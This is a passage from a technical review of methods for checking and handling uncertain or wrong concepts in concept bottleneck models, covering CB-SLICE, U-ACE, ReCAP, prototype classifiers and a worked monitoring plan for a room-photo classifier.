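They applied it to MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and to Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model that answered a fixed question about the three concepts.

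The results differed more between concepts than between models. Hiding more of the blood vessels moved Qwen2.5-VL's blood-vessel score further, with correlations of about 0.57 to 0.71 in the four image collections. The model's correlations for lesions and the optic disc were below 0.45 and not statistically significant.

When Mollapour and colleagues added a date to the photographs, the explanation of Qwen2.5-VL's lesion score hardly changed, with an overlap of at least 0.98. This may be because the score barely responds to anything, since it barely responds even to lesions. Adding a hospital logo changed most of MedSAM's explanation for blood vessels, with an overlap of only 0.25 to 0.43.

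MedSAM's lesion results are hard to reconcile. Hiding lesions changed the lesion score fairly consistently, but in all four collections, the regions the test marked as important contained lesions less often than expected by chance. At least one of these measurements is probably unreliable for small lesions, which take up only part of a region. Several of the paper's location scores for Qwen2.5-VL can't help resolve the conflict because they are identical to its figures for how well the trees fitted, apparently due to a copying error.

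Tests like this can detect incorrect concepts that depend on the wrong part of the image. Repeating the analysis or adding irrelevant marks to the image can also reveal inconsistency. On unchanged photographs, the importance scores varied little between runs. But the test can't find a concept that nobody listed. It also can't show that a concept influenced a diagnosis, since neither model was making one. To show that, a developer needs a test of the output, such as Kumar and Ahuja's SURF.

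### What do the wrong answers have in common?

Users are more likely to report a wrong answer than a wrong concept. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a CBM's wrong answers to look for faulty concepts.

The method first looks for concepts that could have changed the wrong answers. If $\hat c_i$ is the probability the model gives concept $i$, $\hat y$ is its distribution over answers, and $\hat y_{i=v}$ is that distribution after setting the concept to $v$, the score for one image is

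$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y).$$

It averages these scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. Next, it groups misclassified images that have similar predicted and true values for these concepts. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

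Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weaknesses, such as birds on unusual backgrounds. With jointly trained CBMs, 83% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching groups belonged to the known problem group. The best competing method on each dataset scored 50% to 86%. CB-SLICE also found an unexpected fault in a model that adds two handwritten digits. The model often read a 3 on the right as a 2, so it answered 5 instead of 6 for 3 + 3.

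A CBM's final classifier can fail even when every concept score is right, as with the kitchen that had a refrigerator but no stove in view. The paper is therefore wrong to justify the method by saying that systematic errors in a CBM "must originate" in its concept predictions.

CB-SLICE's own results include errors the model made even though it had detected the relevant concepts correctly. In the digit data, 90% of the images with two 1s were red. The model often failed on the others because its final classifier had rarely seen two 1s that weren't red. Elsewhere the paper says only that errors "commonly" come from concepts, which is easier to defend.

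A concept intervention, which replaces the predicted concept values with the true ones, separates these causes. If the answer stays wrong, the problem is in the weights or the concept list.

CB-SLICE can therefore find incorrect concepts, and a group with correct concepts but wrong answers may point to a missing one. But it can't name a concept that isn't on the list, and it has two other blind spots:

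- It examines only wrong answers, so it misses every case where the answer is right and the concepts are wrong.
- The formula gives little weight to confident mistakes. If the model gives a visible stove a probability of 0.01, the large change from setting it to 1 counts for only 1%.

The grouping step also needs true concept labels, but only for the selected concepts in misclassified images.

### How uncertain is the importance of a concept?

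When an analyst fits an explanation to a finished network, the probe dataset may contain few examples of a concept, or none. Most methods still report a single number for its importance. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, add an interval. Their method, U-ACE, uses CLIP to estimate each concept score and its margin of error, then fits a weight for each concept and pulls the weights of noisy concepts towards zero. In a simplified case, the weight is approximately

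$$v_k = \frac{u_k \cdot w}{u_k \cdot u_k + \lambda\sigma_k^2},$$

where $u_k$ is the average direction for concept $k$, $\sigma_k^2$ measures how much that direction varies, $w$ is the direction the network uses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If both products are 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, a concept with no noise gets a weight of 1, while one with $\sigma_k^2 = 4$ gets 0.2.

In one test, a network put red and green images in one class and blue and white images in the other, so red and green should have been equally important. When the probe dataset contained no red images, standard methods could rank green well above red, or the reverse. U-ACE gave a wide interval for red's importance, and the difference between the two colours was no longer statistically significant.

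Piratla and colleagues also repeated Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison of ADE20K and Pascal. With U-ACE, a concept's rank changed by an average of 0.19 between the two datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for other methods. But some of this agreement probably comes from U-ACE ranking rare concepts low on both datasets. If users see only the top concepts, the method has replaced an inconsistent reason with a missing one, and the interval doesn't help unless it is also shown.

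### How uncertain is the concept itself?

Newer work puts an interval on each concept's score rather than on its importance. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) trains several concept extractors on top of one frozen language model and reports the lowest and highest probability for each concept. If the extractors disagree, the model probably needs more training data. A separate output predicts how much human labellers would disagree, for example about whether "The waiter was efficient, I suppose" is praise. If the predicted disagreement is high, more data won't help, and the paper recommends human review.

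The intervals for the concept scores also give an interval for the answer. Suppose the extractors score the stove between 0.1 and 0.7 and the bathtub between 0.1 and 0.5 in the dim photograph of a kitchen. The lead of "kitchen" over "bathroom" is three times the stove score minus three times the bathtub score, so it lies between −1.2 and 1.8. The average still favours "kitchen" by 0.3, but the interval includes negative values, so "bathroom" is possible.

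On restaurant reviews, the version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, predicted human disagreement well, with a correlation of 0.74. Disagreement among extractors correlated much more weakly with wrong answers, at 0.25. Mukherjee and colleagues measured errors in the answers rather than in the concepts, so that second result doesn't show how many wrong concepts the intervals would catch.

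Confident mistakes are the main weakness of all these methods. Extractors trained on the same faulty labels can all make the same error, such as detecting a boat in every lake. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows examples where a probabilistic CBM reported low uncertainty for concepts that were hard to see, and MixCEM has the same problem. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) works at an earlier stage. It measures the uncertainty of labels written by a language model and uses it in training.

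Another warning sign is a concept score that changes when a developer replaces the final classifier and retrains the model. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) investigates this problem. The check is useful only if the concept extractor and classifier are trained together, because a frozen extractor gives the same scores whichever classifier follows it.

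### Leaving out doubtful concepts

A model can also abstain from giving a value for a concept when it is too uncertain. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) describes an early version that abstains from the whole explanation. If no concept has a probability of at least 0.75, the model ignores its concepts and predicts the answer directly through a second output.

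They tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, where the task was to classify each object as alive or not. They removed more and more of the concept labels from the training data.

| Concept labels removed | Answers right, ordinary CBM | Answers right, abstaining CBM | Answers with an explanation, abstaining CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
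| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

The few remaining explanations were good, with F1 scores above 0.9. But in the last row, the model classified 199 out of 200 images without an explanation. Accuracy and explanation quality alone don't show this, so any report on an abstaining system should include how often it abstains.

*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) lets a model abstain on individual concepts. The extractor processes each image several times with random parts of the network switched off. If a concept's score varies too much, the model records "no answer" for that concept. The system then chooses concepts one at a time, giving priority to those that best separate the possible diagnoses, and removes any that aren't needed for the diagnosis.

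Across five medical datasets, the best earlier method based 27.1% of its correct diagnoses on at least one wrong concept. ReCAP reduced this to 9.6% and was also more accurate. It used fewer than half as many concepts, which by itself leaves fewer chances for error. If mistakes are independent and equally likely for every concept, using half as many would reduce 27.1% to

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.271} \approx 14.6\%.$$

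By this rough estimate, shorter explanations account for most of the improvement. Taking uncertainty into account didn't guarantee better reliability by itself, since two earlier methods that did so were less reliable on average than one that didn't.

Abstention can also create a new kind of leakage, because ReCAP's diagnosis can depend on "no answer" as well as on "present" and "absent". If the extractor is often uncertain about streaks in melanomas, the missing answer becomes evidence for melanoma, although it isn't a medical sign.

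*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures uncertainty by comparing several CBMs that are about equally accurate. If too many disagree, the system abstains and asks an expert for a limited number of concept values. Its results suggest that this comparison gives a more precise signal than repeated runs of one model. Comparing the models' main concepts would also reveal inconsistent justifications, which most of the checks above miss.

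### A classifier that tolerates wrong concepts

Developers can also make the final classifier less sensitive to mistakes. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, replace its weights with a prototype for each class, a list of the concepts that should be present or absent. The model chooses the class whose prototype $p_j$ is closest to the concept scores $\hat c$:

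$$d(\hat c, p_j) = \sum_k |\hat c_k - p_{jk}|.$$

In the room example, the prototypes for stove, tiles and bathtub would be (1, 1, 0) for a kitchen and (0, 1, 1) for a bathroom. The dim photograph has the scores (0.4, 1, 0.3), so its distance is 0.9 from "kitchen" and 1.1 from "bathroom". The clear photograph has a distance of 0 from "kitchen". Both photographs are closest to "kitchen", but the dim one's larger distance is a warning. Of that distance, 0.6 comes from the faint stove and 0.3 from the bathtub that isn't there.

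Zhang, Barry and Brandao compared this prototype classifier with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on images of birds, skin lesions and everyday objects. They flipped up to 50% of the concept predictions in each test image, moving each selected score to a random value on the other side of 0.5. Both classifiers became less accurate, but the prototype classifier did better on all three datasets, especially with moderate or heavy noise. They suggest that a few wrong concepts with large weights can decide the result of logistic regression, while the distance to a prototype weights every concept equally. Without noise, the prototype classifier was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than logistic regression.

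This makes the answers more robust but doesn't correct any concepts, so the distance also has to trigger a warning or a refusal.

Rejection removed many correct answers on the bird photographs. The limit on the distance was meant to keep the right species in the model's answer for at least 95% of images. The prototype model rejected 53.3% of the images and correctly classified 95.0% of the rest, so it gave the right species for only about 44% of all images. Without rejection, it was right for 76.0%, so it would have classified more than half of the rejected images correctly. The 95% guarantee applies only if new images resemble those used to set the limit, which apparently wasn't true here.

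### Choosing checks for one classifier

Suppose a property website uses a post-hoc CBM to sort photos by room and shows the main concepts behind each answer. The model has 40 concepts, and CLIP generated the training labels. Staff can add a few thousand concept labels before launch and about 1,500 a month afterwards.

Staff check the concept names first, because every later check depends on them. They look at 25 photographs with a high "stove" score and 25 with a low one, and find stoves in 20 of the first group and 2 of the second. They then weight these counts by each group's share of all photographs. If 10% of photographs get a high score, high-scoring photographs with stoves make up 8% of the total and low-scoring ones with stoves make up 7.2%. The extractor therefore finds only about 53% of stoves, and its F1 score is 0.63. Without the weighting, it would appear to find 20 of 22 stoves,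 with an F1 score of 0.85. The weighted estimate is rough because the sample contains only two missed stoves, so most further labels should go to low-scoring photographs.

For concepts that pass, staff cover parts of some photographs, as Raman and colleagues did, to find scores that don't depend on the object. They also blur copies of the same photographs to see which concepts are too unstable to keep.

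After launch, the monthly labels go to two samples:

- **200 reported mistakes, with five influential concepts each.** Staff enter the true values and recompute the answers. If 120 become right, the extractor caused those mistakes. If most of the other 80 show refrigerators and no stove, "refrigerator" belongs on the list.
- **160 randomly chosen right answers, with the top three concepts each.** This is the only part of the plan that measures how often a right answer comes with a wrong reason. If 24 of the 160 do, the rate is about 15%, give or take 6 percentage points.

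Running a second CBM, trained with a different seed, on the same photographs can show how often the main reason changes between the two models. This comparison needs no labels. When a new group of sellers starts uploading pictures, the classifier that distinguishes two datasets can show whether the old results still apply.

The website also has to decide when to withhold a concept. If $p$ is the chance that a displayed concept is wrong, $H$ is the harm of showing a wrong one and $M$ is the harm of withholding a right one, it should withhold the concept when

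$$pH > (1-p)M.$$

If a wrong reason does four times as much harm as a missing one, the limit is 20%. The model's own probabilities may be overconfident, so staff should estimate $p$ from the labelled samples. The page should then say "stove: uncertain" instead of dropping the stove from the list, because users can check a doubtful concept only if they can see it.
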